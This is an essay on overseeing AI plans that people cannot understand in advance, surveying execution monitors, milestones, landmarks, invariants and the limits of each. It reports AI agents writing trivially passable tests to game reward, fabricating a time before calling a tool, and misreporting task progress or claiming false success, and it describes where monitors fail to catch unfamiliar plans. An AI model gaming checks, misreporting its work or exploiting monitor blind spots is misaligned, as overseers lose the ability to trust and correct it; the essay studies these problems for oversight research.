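# Monitoring AI plans during execution when the overseer cannot understand them in advance

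## Why an overseer may have to judge a plan while it runs

Execution monitoring is the practice of watching a plan as it runs and deciding whether to let it continue. *Execution Monitoring* (Fritz, 2005), a survey of research on robots and software agents, gives nearly the same definition. Engineers have worked on the problem for decades, mostly with plans they had written themselves or could at least read. The problem is harder when the plan comes from an AI system that searches possibilities people do not, because people may be unable to tell from the plan's description whether it is good.

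In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. The uncontainability is "strong" when the agent uses facts people do not know to form strategies they could not recognise beforehand as successful. His example is an 11th-century homeowner who wants a cooler house. The owner would understand a proposal to run cold river water over some surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would make no sense to them unless someone ran the machine or explained it, because they lack the facts about the world that make it work. An agent can be unpredictable in this way without being cleverer overall, if it searches among possibilities that people handle badly.

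The proviso about not running the machine matters a good deal, because once the machine runs, its owner can feel the room get cooler. The owner still has no idea why this happens, but can tell that the machine does what its inventor promised, and could tell fairly soon if it did not.

In this example the inventor is the *planner*, the human or AI system that chooses the steps of a plan. The owner is the *overseer*, the person or body responsible for deciding whether the plan may start and whether it may continue. Judging the sketch before anyone takes a step is *approval in advance*. If the owner tells a servant to sit in the room and call out when it gets warmer, the servant is a *monitor*, a person, program or AI model that watches a plan run and can raise an alarm. If the servant also writes down what the machine did and how warm the room was each hour, that record is a *trace*, the recorded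 sequence of actions and observations a plan produces as it runs. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) divides the overseer's job differently. It uses "control" for operational measures before or during deployment, and "oversight" for governance and for review after the fact. It treats the ability to detect failures as the one thing every form of oversight needs.

An experiment with a real air conditioner suggests that owners can learn less from a cool room than one might think. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, Wentworth (2022) ran a portable unit with its single hose and then with a second, cardboard one, to support the claim that buyers put up with a badly inefficient design because they do not notice the problem. Wentworth predicted beforehand that the second hose would widen the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature by at least 50%, but the gap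 widened by 10% on the low fan setting and 19% on the high one. The room stayed about 13°F cooler than outdoors even with the unit switched off, so most of the gap had nothing to do with the unit. Measured against the switched-off room, the unit on high fan cooled by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two. That is the factor of two Wentworth had expected, though Wentworth chose this comparison after seeing the data and told readers to be suspicious of it. One commenter objected that both versions made the room comfortable and that most buyers want nothing more.

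Feeling cool air is therefore decent evidence that the machine cools, but not of how well it does so. Even someone with thermometers all around the room chose a measure that mostly reflected something other than how well the machine cooled.

### Moves and outcomes

If an overseer cannot follow a plan, studying it harder before giving permission may not help. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character. The editor John Campbell sent it back, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. To see why the principle holds, suppose you could predict where the chess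 program Deep Blue would move in any position. You could then make those moves yourself and play as well as Deep Blue, so if you play worse, you can't always predict its moves. The argument doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, because people can play it perfectly.

A reader of that entry objected that one could predict every move by working through Deep Blue's computations on paper. That is right in principle, but it would take an absurdly long time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already identified the problem of time in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He granted that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but saw no reason why they should do so faster than the machine operates. Criticism of the machine may then arrive long after it has stopped being relevant.

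As people grow more confident of a chess program's strength, they become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind and adds that it means we are not completely helpless when reasoning about minds smarter than our own. Deep Blue's programmers could not intuit its moves, but they knew the criterion it used to choose them, so they could expect it to win. It follows that a surprising move from a strong player is more likely to be good than a blunder. An overseer in the programmers' position does better to look at where the game is heading than to dispute individual moves.

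That confidence depends on knowing what the program selects for. The rules of chess define a win, and the programmers wrote the search that looked for one. But if an overseer is unsure what an AI planner is aiming at, evidence of the planner's skill suggests only that it will probably achieve its aim, not what that aim is.

Results can also come too late. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared such an owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. The power to switch a machine off is of little use to people who do not know when to use it. The householder's case is about the easiest possible, because the room cools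 within hours and a warm room harms nobody.

### The price of plans people can follow

One response is to have the planner produce only plans that people understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked out a way to train for this. They picture a "spotlight" on the strategies that human experts can follow, and observe that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, does not stay inside the spotlight. In *MONA* (2025) they keep it there by changing what each step earns. An ordinary agent in state *s* learns to choose the action *a* that maximises its immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards, so it can pick up long manoeuvres whose early steps pay off only at the end. Their agent learns to maximise

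*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make that estimate without looking at what the action led to. A step that prepares some opaque manoeuvre earns nothing extra unless the overseer can see the point of it.

In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. The agent trained with MONA scored lower on the measured reward but much better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The researchers acknowledge that an agent trained this way will not learn strategies that nobody understands, whether harmful or excellent. They describe a trade-off between novel excellence and the strength of the evidence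 that a system's actions are beneficial. In January 2025 they advised against using the method on the systems of the day, whose risks they considered limited.

Restricting a planner to plans people can follow makes it less useful, but without that restriction overseers can no longer approve its plans in advance. People disagree about how serious this dilemma is. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) takes the extreme position that an AI whose action sequence people can fully understand before it acts is much weaker than humans in that domain, and that people cannot inspect a powerful AI's output and determine whether the consequences will be good. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) calls the claim that humans could not verify such proposals probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking a solution is far easier than finding one in virtually every domain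 of practical research and development.

Christiano describes ordinary research more accurately, but much of the checking in research and development is done by building and testing. A chemist who doubts a proposed synthesis runs it on a small scale. Christiano does not distinguish this kind of checking from checking on paper, which can be much harder. Anyone standing in the room can easily verify that the air conditioner works, but verifying it from the sketch is close to impossible. To the extent that verification is easy because of trials, this supports judging plans as they run more than approving them beforehand. Relying on trials also assumes that they are safe to run, which Yudkowsky doubts for the most powerful systems.

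Users of AI agents have already started to give up approving actions in advance. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, lets users approve each action or let the agent proceed on its own. New users let everything through in about 20% of sessions, according to *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's news report on a study by Anthropic. After roughly 750 sessions, the share passes 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at around 9% of work steps compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a classifier runs on each of the agent's tool calls, the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, according to its announcement *Auto mode is now the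 default in Claude Code*. Most of these users could presumably have followed the individual steps and got tired of reading them, so the figures are limited evidence about plans that nobody can follow. Manheim and Homewood doubt that reading the steps would help much anyway, because even the developers of a complex program often do not understand the impact of a change to its code. They argue that watching an AI make such changes in real time is therefore not meaningful oversight, though tests can still check the resulting code.

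### Bainbridge's impossible task

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the overseer's problem decades before these systems existed. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about industrial process plants, where a computer ran the process and a human operator monitored it to make sure it ran properly.

1. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and yet it asks the operator to monitor whether the computer is working.
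2. If people can fully specify the decisions, the computer makes them faster than the operator could, taking more dimensions into account and using more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules.
3. What remains is to monitor at "some meta-level", asking whether the computer's decisions look acceptable.
4. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not adequate to these decisions, the operator has no adequate standard of acceptability to apply. Bainbridge concludes that the monitor has "an impossible task".

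She also saw that if an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that the operator can follow, even when this is not the most efficient way to decide. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace the computer's reasoning back to where the disagreement begins.

The second, third and fourth steps all concern decisions. They apply because the operator has to judge whether the computer chose well, and the operator is worse than the computer at choosing. Noticing that a tank is overflowing doesn't take that skill. Bainbridge makes a similar point elsewhere in the same paper, when she considers how a computer might catch the operator's mistakes. Unless the operator must follow a specific sequence, she advises checking the effects of actions, because such a check makes no assumptions about the strategy behind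 them. The same reasoning applies when the operator is checking the computer, and it is probably the best short case for monitoring the execution of plans one does not understand.

Other parts of her argument apply just as much to monitoring results. In complex modes of operation, the monitor needs to know what the process should be doing at each moment. In a batch process, for instance, the variables have to follow a particular path over time, so a reading that is fine at noon may indicate a problem at one o'clock. An automatic system can also hide a developing failure by correcting for it, which holds the readings steady until the system can no longer compensate. An overseer who looks only at results would see no problem until quite late. She also worries about whether people can keep watching a quiet display for long, and whether an operator who has only watched can safely shut down the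 process or take over.

### What a monitor has to know

An overseer can check a plan's results without understanding the planner's reasons, but someone still has to decide which results indicate a problem. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of robots that act as agents, describes monitoring as judging whether execution is progressing, has finished, has failed or has violated a constraint. Monitors can make these judgements before, during or after an action. A monitor that waits until afterwards has the full trace and can work out what caused a failure, but by then it may be too late to intervene.

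The most useful way to distinguish monitors is by how much information about the plan they require. *Programming and execution of skill-based human-robot-crane collaborative tasks* (2026) distinguishes analytical monitors, which compare quantities derived from different sets of variables; data-driven monitors, which usually apply statistics to incoming measurements; and knowledge-based monitors, which imitate how human experts solve problems. If no expert understands the plan, a knowledge-based monitor has no one to imitate. Fritz reviewed a wider range of systems, which can be roughly ordered from those that depend heavily on the plan to those that don't use it at all.

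The most demanding monitors need the plan and a description of each action's effects. Before each step, the control program of Shakey, an early mobile robot, checked whether the facts that the remaining steps relied on still held. Such a monitor can detect a failure well before the plan ends, but only if someone has correctly described what every action requires and what it brings about. Our 11th-century householder could not provide that description. In Wentworth's two-hose test, the exhaust came out at 112 to 119°F on a day when the outside air was at most 88°F, so anyone who felt it without knowing the principle would reasonably conclude that the machine was a heater.

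A monitor doesn't need to be given the plan if its builders know the goal and the domain. Fritz describes a system by Dix and colleagues that monitors a group of software agents by reading the messages they send each other. Before the agents start, the system generates the set of plans that would achieve their objectives. As each message arrives, it eliminates the plans that don't fit, and it raises an alert when no plans are left or when too long passes without a message. The agents can switch plans freely as long as at least one plan in the set remains. The weakness here is that the set contains only plans that the builders' model of the domain can generate, so a brilliant plan from outside that model would empty the set and trigger the alert.

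A monitor with a list of forbidden outcomes does not need the plan's goal. Fritz adapts an example about a woodcutter whose doctor has told her to rest whenever she is badly tired. Her plan schedules a rest after three chops, but she is exhausted after two. She can still carry out the next step, so a monitor that checked only whether the plan was feasible would let her continue until she fainted. A monitor that applied the doctor's rule and could measure her fatigue would stop her, whatever she was planning. However, it would not detect a danger the doctor had not thought of.

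Finally, a monitor may have only a record of normal behaviour from which to learn what to expect. This approach requires the least understanding of the system. Fritz cites work on learning from experience whether a task will finish before its deadline, but he did not use the approach himself because he wanted to monitor a plan correctly the first time it was executed, without test runs to collect data. An overseer of an untried plan has the same problem, since there are no earlier runs to learn from.

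## Milestones: checking that a plan is still on course

A milestone is a condition that should hold by some point if a plan is working. An overseer can check milestones without understanding the plan, but most of the difficulty is in identifying them. If the overseer has the list of steps and a description of what each step does, a program can work out the milestones without anyone understanding the strategy. If the overseer has only the goal, the program has to look for conditions that must hold at some point in every plan that reaches the goal, which is harder and less reliable.

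### Fetching a box from the next room

Programs have used lists of steps to monitor plans for more than fifty years. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how the robot Shakey used one program, STRIPS, to write plans and another, PLANEX, to supervise them. For every action, STRIPS needs the preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the robot can act, a delete list of the facts that the action makes false, and an add list of the facts that it makes true. For instance, to go through a door, the robot must be in one of the two rooms that the door connects. The action deletes the fact that the robot is in the old room and adds the fact that it is in the new one.

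In their example, the robot is in room R1 and a box is in room R2. Door D1 joins these two rooms, and door D2 leads from R2 to R3. The goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS works backwards from this goal. It finds that pushing the box through D1 would achieve the goal, but the robot has to be in R2 to do that. It then finds that going through D1 would put the robot in R2, which the robot can do immediately. The plan has two steps: go through D1 into R2, then push the box back through D1 into R1.

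PLANEX receives this plan as a *triangle table*. The first column holds facts from the starting situation. Each later column lists the facts that one step adds, and each fact is repeated in the rows below until a later step deletes it. An asterisk marks each fact that STRIPS used to prove that a step was possible or, in the last row, that the goal was met.

| | True from the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 |
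|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 (go to R2) | robot in R1\*; D1 joins R1 and R2\* | | |
| Before step 2 (push the box) | box in R2\*; D1 joins R1 and R2\* | robot in R2\* | |
| At the end | the object is a box\* | | box in R1\*; robot in R1 |

To find out what the plan still needs from step 2 onwards, take the row for step 2 and extend it downwards as a rectangle, without including any further columns. The marked facts inside this rectangle are the *kernel* for step 2. They are everything that the remaining steps need and will not supply for themselves. Leaving out the fact that the object is a box, which never changes, the kernels are:

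- Kernel 3: the box is in R1. Nothing remains to be done.
- Kernel 2: the robot and the box are both in R2, and D1 joins R1 and R2. The push remains.
- Kernel 1: the robot is in R1, the box is in R2, and D1 joins the two rooms. Both steps remain.

After every action, PLANEX checks the kernels in order, starting from the goal, and continues from the first one that is true. If the robot sets off for R2 but its wheels slip and it stays in R1, kernel 1 is still true, so PLANEX repeats the step. If somebody carries the box into R1 in the meantime, kernel 3, the goal, is true, so PLANEX stops.

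Now suppose someone moves the box into R3 while the robot is going through D1. Kernel 3 is false because the box is not in R1, and kernels 2 and 1 are false because it is not in R2. With no true kernel, PLANEX reports that no part of the plan will work from here and calls on STRIPS for a new one before the robot has tried to push anything. In practice, PLANEX uses a generalised table in which the box may be in any suitable room, so it would first check whether the plan works with R3 in place of R2. It doesn't, because no door leads directly from R3 into R1.

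This procedure doesn't use the reasons for the steps in a plan, so a program could build the same kind of table for a hundred bizarre steps and notice a broken precondition long before the step that needs it. The drawback is that the actions must be described. Shakey's world had seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes, and a typical state of it took about 160 axioms to describe.

The description also has to include the effects that matter. PLANEX jumps to the latest kernel that is true, so it skips steps that have become unnecessary. Fikes and colleagues point out that this corrects some of STRIPS's blunders, such as a step followed by another that undoes it. With a plan that nobody understands, PLANEX could also skip a step that is needed. Suppose a planner sends the robot out of a room and straight back in because the movement recalibrates a sensor, but nobody has listed recalibration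 among the effects. The situations before and after the detour look identical in the table, so PLANEX would skip it.

Some current systems keep the planner within a set of described actions for this reason. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (Borrajo, Canonaco and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for office tasks at JPMorganChase. A language model translates an employee's request into a starting situation and a set of goals, and a classical planner then finds the steps. The system checks whether each action succeeded and replans if one fails. It uses a classical planner because the resulting plans are guaranteed to be valid as long as the actions are described correctly, while a language model's plans would have no such guarantee. People write a fixed set of action descriptions for each application, so the planner may combine actions in ways nobody expected, but it can't invent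 a new kind of action.

### Which facts are worth checking

A monitor can find a kernel by reasoning backwards from the goal, which planning researchers call *regression*. Regressing a condition φ through an action *o* gives a new condition, Regr(φ, *o*), that holds in a situation if and only if performing *o* there leads to φ. The monitor regresses the goal through the last step, regresses the result through the step before that, and so on, until it has a condition for every point in the plan.

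Working out which facts the rest of a plan depends on is harder when some facts follow from others by rules, or *axioms*. In a lift-scheduling problem, for instance, no action directly sets whether a floor is reachable. In *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, Little and Muise (2026) start from the situation the plan expects at a given point and collect the basic facts from which the necessary ones follow. They then remove, one at a time, the basic facts the plan can do without. In a domain based on an optical telegraph protocol, 73% of the basic variables did not matter at an average step. A naive method that kept every basic fact whenever an axiom might be involved could drop only 7%.

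A plan that depends on fewer facts can survive more disturbances. Little and Muise changed one variable at a random point in each plan, 10,000 times per problem, and counted how often the altered situation still satisfied one of the plan's conditions. In the lift domain, this happened in 67% of trials on the smallest problem and 48% on the largest. In a maze whose walls shift, the rate fell from 41% on the smallest problem to 0.2% on the largest, and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it was about 0.25% for both. They conclude that the monitor avoided replanning roughly half of the time across all domains. That seems high, since the rates they list average 37% for the smallest problems and 19% for the largest.

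A monitor of this kind can also raise a false alarm. Little and Muise's conditions are sufficient for the plan to succeed, but because they are approximate, they are not always necessary. The plan may therefore still succeed when none of them holds.

All this assumes that looking is free. Boutilier (2013), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, asks when a check is worth its cost. His example is a drive from A through B to C, where the road from B to C may be blocked. Checking the road at B has the expected value

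EVOI(*B*) = Pr(*B*) · (*v*(π_B) − *v*(π_fail)),

where Pr(*B*) is the probability that the road is blocked by then, *v*(π_B) is the value of the best alternative route from B, and *v*(π_fail) is the value of finding out by driving into the blockage. The driver should check if this exceeds the cost of checking.

Checking a plan partway through is often not worthwhile. In one of Boutilier's test problems, each precondition has a 1% chance of failing at every step. Someone who learns of a failure just before the third step can switch to an alternative worth 4, rather than running into the failure and ending up with 2. A precondition that held at the start has about a 2% chance of having failed by the third step, so even a perfect check adds only about 0.02 × (4 − 2) = 0.04 to the plan's expected value, while making the check subtracts 0.7.

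Finding the best policy for a whole plan is much harder, because the value of checking now depends on whether one will check again later. An exact solution to this three-step problem took 2.7 hours to compute. Boutilier's approximation, which treats each precondition separately, took about six seconds and came within 5% of the best value on average, though it was 17% off in the worst case. It took about four hours on a 400-step plan.

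An overseer of an opaque plan can probably estimate *v*(π_B), since the alternative is usually something people already know how to do. The probability of failure and the loss from continuing anyway are harder to estimate. Still, the formula implies that even an unlikely failure justifies expensive checks if continuing with a broken plan would be disastrous and stopping would only be disappointing.

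### Watching an agent whose plan is unknown

Sometimes the overseer can see what an agent does but not what it intends to do next. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments*, study this problem for agents that have promised each other to achieve a goal. The observer knows the goal, sees every action, and has a model of all the possible actions in the domain. It must decide whether the other agent is still pursuing the goal.

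Their method relies on landmarks. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011), by Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, defines these as facts that must be true at some point during the execution of any plan that solves a given task. Suppose a box has to get from a depot in one city to an airport in another, and the model contains one truck, which stays in the first city, and one plane. In every solution, the truck must at some point be at the depot with the box, the box must later be at the first city's airport, and it must then be in the plane at the second airport. An observer can expect these facts to come true while knowing nothing about the agent's plan except that it solves the task.

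The method of Pereira and colleagues works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, extract the landmarks for the goal.
2. Predict the next useful actions. If a landmark is true now, these are the actions that have it as a precondition. If a landmark is one action away, they are the available actions that would make it true.
3. After the agent acts, estimate how many actions away the goal is.
4. Count the action as unhelpful if it was not among the predictions and the estimated distance has gone up.
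5. Conclude that the agent has abandoned the goal if the number of unhelpful actions exceeds θ times the number of actions observed, where θ is the observer's tolerance.

The distance estimates come from heuristics that planners use to guide their search. Several of these ignore that actions can delete facts, which makes them quick to compute but sometimes wrong. The method also looks for facts that no action can restore, since an agent that deletes one may no longer be able to reach the goal.

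In their worked example, a plane is committed to delivering one box to airport A3 and another to A4. It flies to A1 and loads both boxes, then flies to A2 and straight back to A1 before making the two deliveries. The trace has 9 actions, and the method counts the flights to A2 and back as unhelpful. With θ = 0.3, the observer tolerates up to 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 unhelpful actions, so the plane, with two, still counts as committed to its goal.

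That calculation uses the complete trace, and the result changes if the observer applies the rule during the flight. When the plane has just returned to A1, it has performed 5 actions, which allows for only 1.5 unhelpful ones. It has already performed two, so the observer would announce that the plane had abandoned its goal, then have to withdraw that announcement two actions later. To avoid this, the observer would need to know roughly how long the plan will be. In another example by Pereira and colleagues, a truck takes a roundabout route and the tolerance is zero. The method classifies the truck as having abandoned the goal, even though its last move takes it to the place where it must unload.

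The researchers tested the method on eight standard planning domains, using plans in which they had marked the unhelpful steps by hand. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged steps that were unhelpful, and recall is the share of unhelpful steps that the method flagged. The last two columns use the same distance heuristic, Fast-Forward, throughout.

| Domain | Landmarks alone: precision / recall | Distance alone: precision / recall | Combined: precision / recall |
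|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-Log | 18.8% / 72.5% | 47.2% / 94.4% | 100% / 94.4% |
| Depots | 30.7% / 65.4% | 47.2% / 96.2% | 81.2% / 100% |
| Easy-IPC-Grid | 34.9% / 74.0% | 100% / 96.2% | 100% / 100% |
| Ferry | 41.4% / 96.6% | 100% / 78.6% | 88.0% / 78.5% |
| Logistics | 26.3% / 86.9% | 100% / 91.3% | 100% / 91.3% |
| Satellite | 13.1% / 70.2% | 45.5% / 66.7% | 87.5% / 46.6% |
| Sokoban | 1.4% / 21.4% | 5.4% / 14.3% | 80.0% / 57.1% |
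| Zeno-Travel | 32.7% / 76.9% | 82.4% / 100% | 100% / 92.8% |

Landmarks alone produce mostly false alarms. In the Logistics domain, they catch 86.9% of the unhelpful steps, but about three in four of the steps they flag are good. Combining landmarks with distance estimates works much better in most domains. I would not rely on the exact recall figures, though.

The combined method flags a step only if it fails both tests, so it should never catch more than landmarks alone. In Depots, however, it catches 100%, compared with 65.4% for landmarks alone, and the article does not explain the discrepancy.

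Detecting that an agent has abandoned its goal is easier than judging single steps. At the loosest tolerance that Pereira and colleagues report, the method never wrongly flagged an agent that was still pursuing its goal. It detected every abandoned goal in three domains, 80% in three more, and 60% in Satellite and Sokoban. Each domain had ten problems per tolerance, so a single missed case changes these percentages considerably.

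### Detours and missing routes

The unhelpful steps in these tests were truly unhelpful, but an overseer of a novel plan has to account for steps that look unhelpful and actually help. The method has two weaknesses in handling such steps.

A clever detour raises the estimated distance to the goal, just as a pointless one does. Sokoban is probably the best indication of how bad this can get, because a player often has to push a box away from its target to make room for a later move. When Pereira and colleagues used landmarks alone on Sokoban, the method flagged about 70 good moves for every bad one. The method also gives every action the same weight, so a plan that replaces three demanding steps with six easy ones would look worse than the plan it improves on. Raising the tolerance reduces these false alarms, but an agent that really has gone off course then takes longer to detect.

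The other weakness is that a landmark is necessary only within the domain model. "The box is in the plane" is a landmark because the model contains no other way to get between the cities. If the planner finds a railway that the modeller left out, the box will arrive without entering the plane, and the monitor will wait for a milestone that the plan never reaches. A missed landmark means that the plan is either failing or using a route outside the model, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two.

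PLANEX would accept even a very strange detour, as long as the planner supplied the steps and somebody had described their effects. A landmark monitor doesn't need the steps, but it tends to flag detours. Neither can handle an action that nobody has described.

Overseers can reduce the problem by choosing milestones that follow from the goal and not from the usual ways of achieving it. An 11th-century builder who knew only one way to cool a house might expect cold water to run over the walls, and an air conditioner would never meet that milestone. A modern physicist would expect heat from the house to move somewhere else, which happens with both methods. The builder would think the air conditioner was a heater because of its hot exhaust, but the physicist would see the exhaust as a sign that it was working. General milestones like this apply to more kinds of unfamiliar plans, but finding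 them takes knowledge that the overseer may not have.

### Milestones for language-model agents

Agents built on language models often work in software whose state a program can read, so people can write milestones for them as facts in a database. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, did this for 1,032 test scenarios at Apple. In one, a user asks an agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The scenario has four milestones:

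1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent has searched the contacts with the right arguments, either before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent has called the message-sending tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

A program scores the similarity of each turn of the conversation to each milestone from 0 to 1, then matches turns to milestones in the required order so that the average similarity is as high as possible. The agent can take extra steps or recover from errors without losing points. Lu and colleagues also define "minefields", events that must not happen. In one scenario, the agent has no way to find out the current time, so it should never call the tool that calculates time differences. GPT-4 made up a time and called the tool anyway. Hitting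 a minefield reduces the score for the whole run to zero, so a minefield is closer to a rule that holds throughout a plan than to a milestone.

The first and last milestones describe the state of the phone, while the middle two describe the agent's method. An agent that already had the number from an earlier conversation could deliver the message without searching the contacts, but it would lose points. Milestones about states are therefore safer for judging unfamiliar methods, although an agent may sometimes reach the state without doing the intended work. Milestones still take human effort to write and test. Two experts wrote the scenarios, and one of them played the agent to test the milestones. The researchers limited the number of tools to 34 partly to keep this work manageable.

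Other researchers try to avoid writing milestones by training models to estimate progress, usually as a number between 0 and 1. The simplest proxy is elapsed time, but *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) notes that some steps advance a task a lot, while others take a long time and add little. Its estimator uses the share of steps completed, which helped a simulated household robot learn better than time-based estimates did. A single camera image can also mislead, since a table may look the same after the first wipe as after the second. According to *ProgressCompass* (2026), giving current estimators the entire history does not solve this, because they fail to use it to interpret the present moment. *ARS* (2026) builds its progress curve from separately verified events, so the curve can fall when the robot undoes some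 of its work.

These estimators need a reference to compare the current situation with, and a novel plan may not have one. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) has the model find the most similar step in a demonstration of the task and reason from there, but people can't demonstrate a plan they haven't thought of. *PABU* (2026) defines progress by what the agent must achieve, not how, but it still derives the stages from earlier successful runs. If every earlier run located an object before moving it, locating the object becomes a stage, even if a cleverer plan wouldn't need it.

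An overseer could instead ask the agent how far it has got. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested this on simulated customer-service tasks in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*. The agent had to end each message to the customer with a tag for its current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or finished. The researchers worked out the correct tag by replaying the conversation and reading the state of the system. Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks usually left out the tag.

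GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave correct reports at more than 90% of checkpoints before they acted and at 87 to 89% after the task was complete, but at only 6 to 12% in between. Newer models had a different problem. GPT-6 Astra was right at every mid-task checkpoint, once the researchers removed formatting that their program could not read, but at only 48% of checkpoints after completion. When it was wrong there, it always reported an earlier stage. Some of these mistakes may be reasonable, because certain tasks end with a transfer to a human, and an agent might hesitate to call such a task finished.

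The direction of the errors matters for monitoring. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82 to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage that the agent had already left, which makes a plan that is on course look slow. The remaining 10 to 18% marked the task as finished too early, which is more dangerous because the software may stop work in response. In one run, an agent declared success with a connection speed of 27.5 Mbps when the task required at least 200. A successful outcome does not show that the reports were accurate either, since GPT-5.5 completed one task after giving the wrong stage at both of its mid-task checkpoints. Wang and colleagues conclude that software should not decide whether to continue from such reports alone. They could detect the errors only because they could read the true state independently.

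### Predictions made before the plan starts

Even when an overseer has no list of steps, no adequate domain model and no earlier successes to learn from, the planner can commit in advance to predictions that the overseer can measure. For example, the inventor of the air conditioner may be unable to explain refrigeration to a householder, but can predict that the room will be cooler by evening.

*Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes a partial precedent, software that helps people supervise teams of soldiers, vehicles and robots. The plans include some of their own expected outcomes. The software compares incoming reports with these expectations and alerts the human controller when an event threatens the plan. Domain experts judged fewer than 10% of the alerts unwanted. But Wilkins and colleagues required plans that both people and machines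 could understand, whereas with an opaque plan only the predictions would have to be understandable.

Meeting a milestone is stronger evidence that a plan is working if a failing plan would be unlikely to meet it. Suppose that a milestone has a 90% chance of being met if the plan is working and a 60% chance if it is failing. Meeting it multiplies the odds that the plan is working by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, while missing it multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Meeting an easy milestone therefore offers little reassurance, but missing one is a good reason for concern. If a failing plan had only a 10% chance of meeting the milestone, meeting it would multiply the odds by nine.

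Wentworth's test of a portable air conditioner shows how easily one can choose a prediction that would come true whether or not the plan is working. A prediction that the room would be 10°F cooler than outdoors would have come true even with the machine unplugged. The overseer needs to know what would happen if the planner did nothing, and should ask for predictions that differ from that. Keeping the original prediction on record also lets the overseer notice if the planner later switches to a more favourable measure, as Wentworth did.

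A planner whose goal is to continue has an incentive to offer easy predictions, so the overseer should help choose them. The overseer also should not treat every missed prediction as a failure, because a good planner changes its plan when it learns something new. The planner could register revised predictions when it changes the plan, as long as it does so before the results come in. The overseer would then have a record if the planner kept postponing its milestones.

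A warning can also become less useful the later it comes. In Boutilier's three-step problem, the best alternative plan is worth 12 at the first step, 8 at the second and 4 at the third. An overseer should therefore ask for predictions about the early steps in particular. But if the early steps of a long manoeuvre bring benefits only at the end, there may be very little to check early on.

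## Invariants: rules that no acceptable plan may break

An invariant must hold throughout a plan, whatever the plan is, whereas a milestone has to hold only at some point. One example is the doctor's rule that the woodcutter must rest whenever she is badly tired, which the doctor could write without knowing anything else about her plan. The 11th-century householder could also have insisted that an air conditioner must never set the house on fire, injure anyone or cost more than ten silver pennies, and a servant who knew nothing about refrigeration could have checked all three.

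Invariants also don't penalise a plan for being strange, whereas landmark monitors tend to. A rule against deleting files without permission is unrelated to the goal, so a plan with forty baffling steps that delete nothing passes as easily as the textbook method. The drawback is that a plan can obey every rule and still make no progress toward the goal.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists call a rule that something bad never happens a *safety property*, and a requirement that something good eventually happens a *liveness property*. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the difference exact. They model an execution σ as an infinite sequence of states (if a program stops, its last state repeats for ever) and a property *P* as a set of executions. *P* is a safety property if

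σ ∉ *P* implies that, for some *i*, σᵢβ ∉ *P* for every β,

where σᵢ is the first *i* states of σ and β is any continuation. In other words, an execution that breaks the rule does so by some identifiable step, and nothing that happens later can repair it. *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has some continuation β with αβ ∈ *P*, so it is never too late for the good thing to happen.

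"The agent never emails the customer list to an outsider" is a safety property, and a monitor can prove a breach by detecting one such email. "The agent eventually finishes the report" is a liveness property. A report that isn't finished after a day may be finished after two, so no finite trace can refute this claim, or the claim that "this plan will eventually succeed".

The definition allows any continuation, including physically impossible ones. A monitor with a model of the world can sometimes rule those out and reach conclusions it otherwise couldn't. If the model includes only one copy of the data and that copy has burned, the monitor can conclude that the report will never be finished. As with landmarks, this conclusion depends on the model being right, and the planner may know of another copy.

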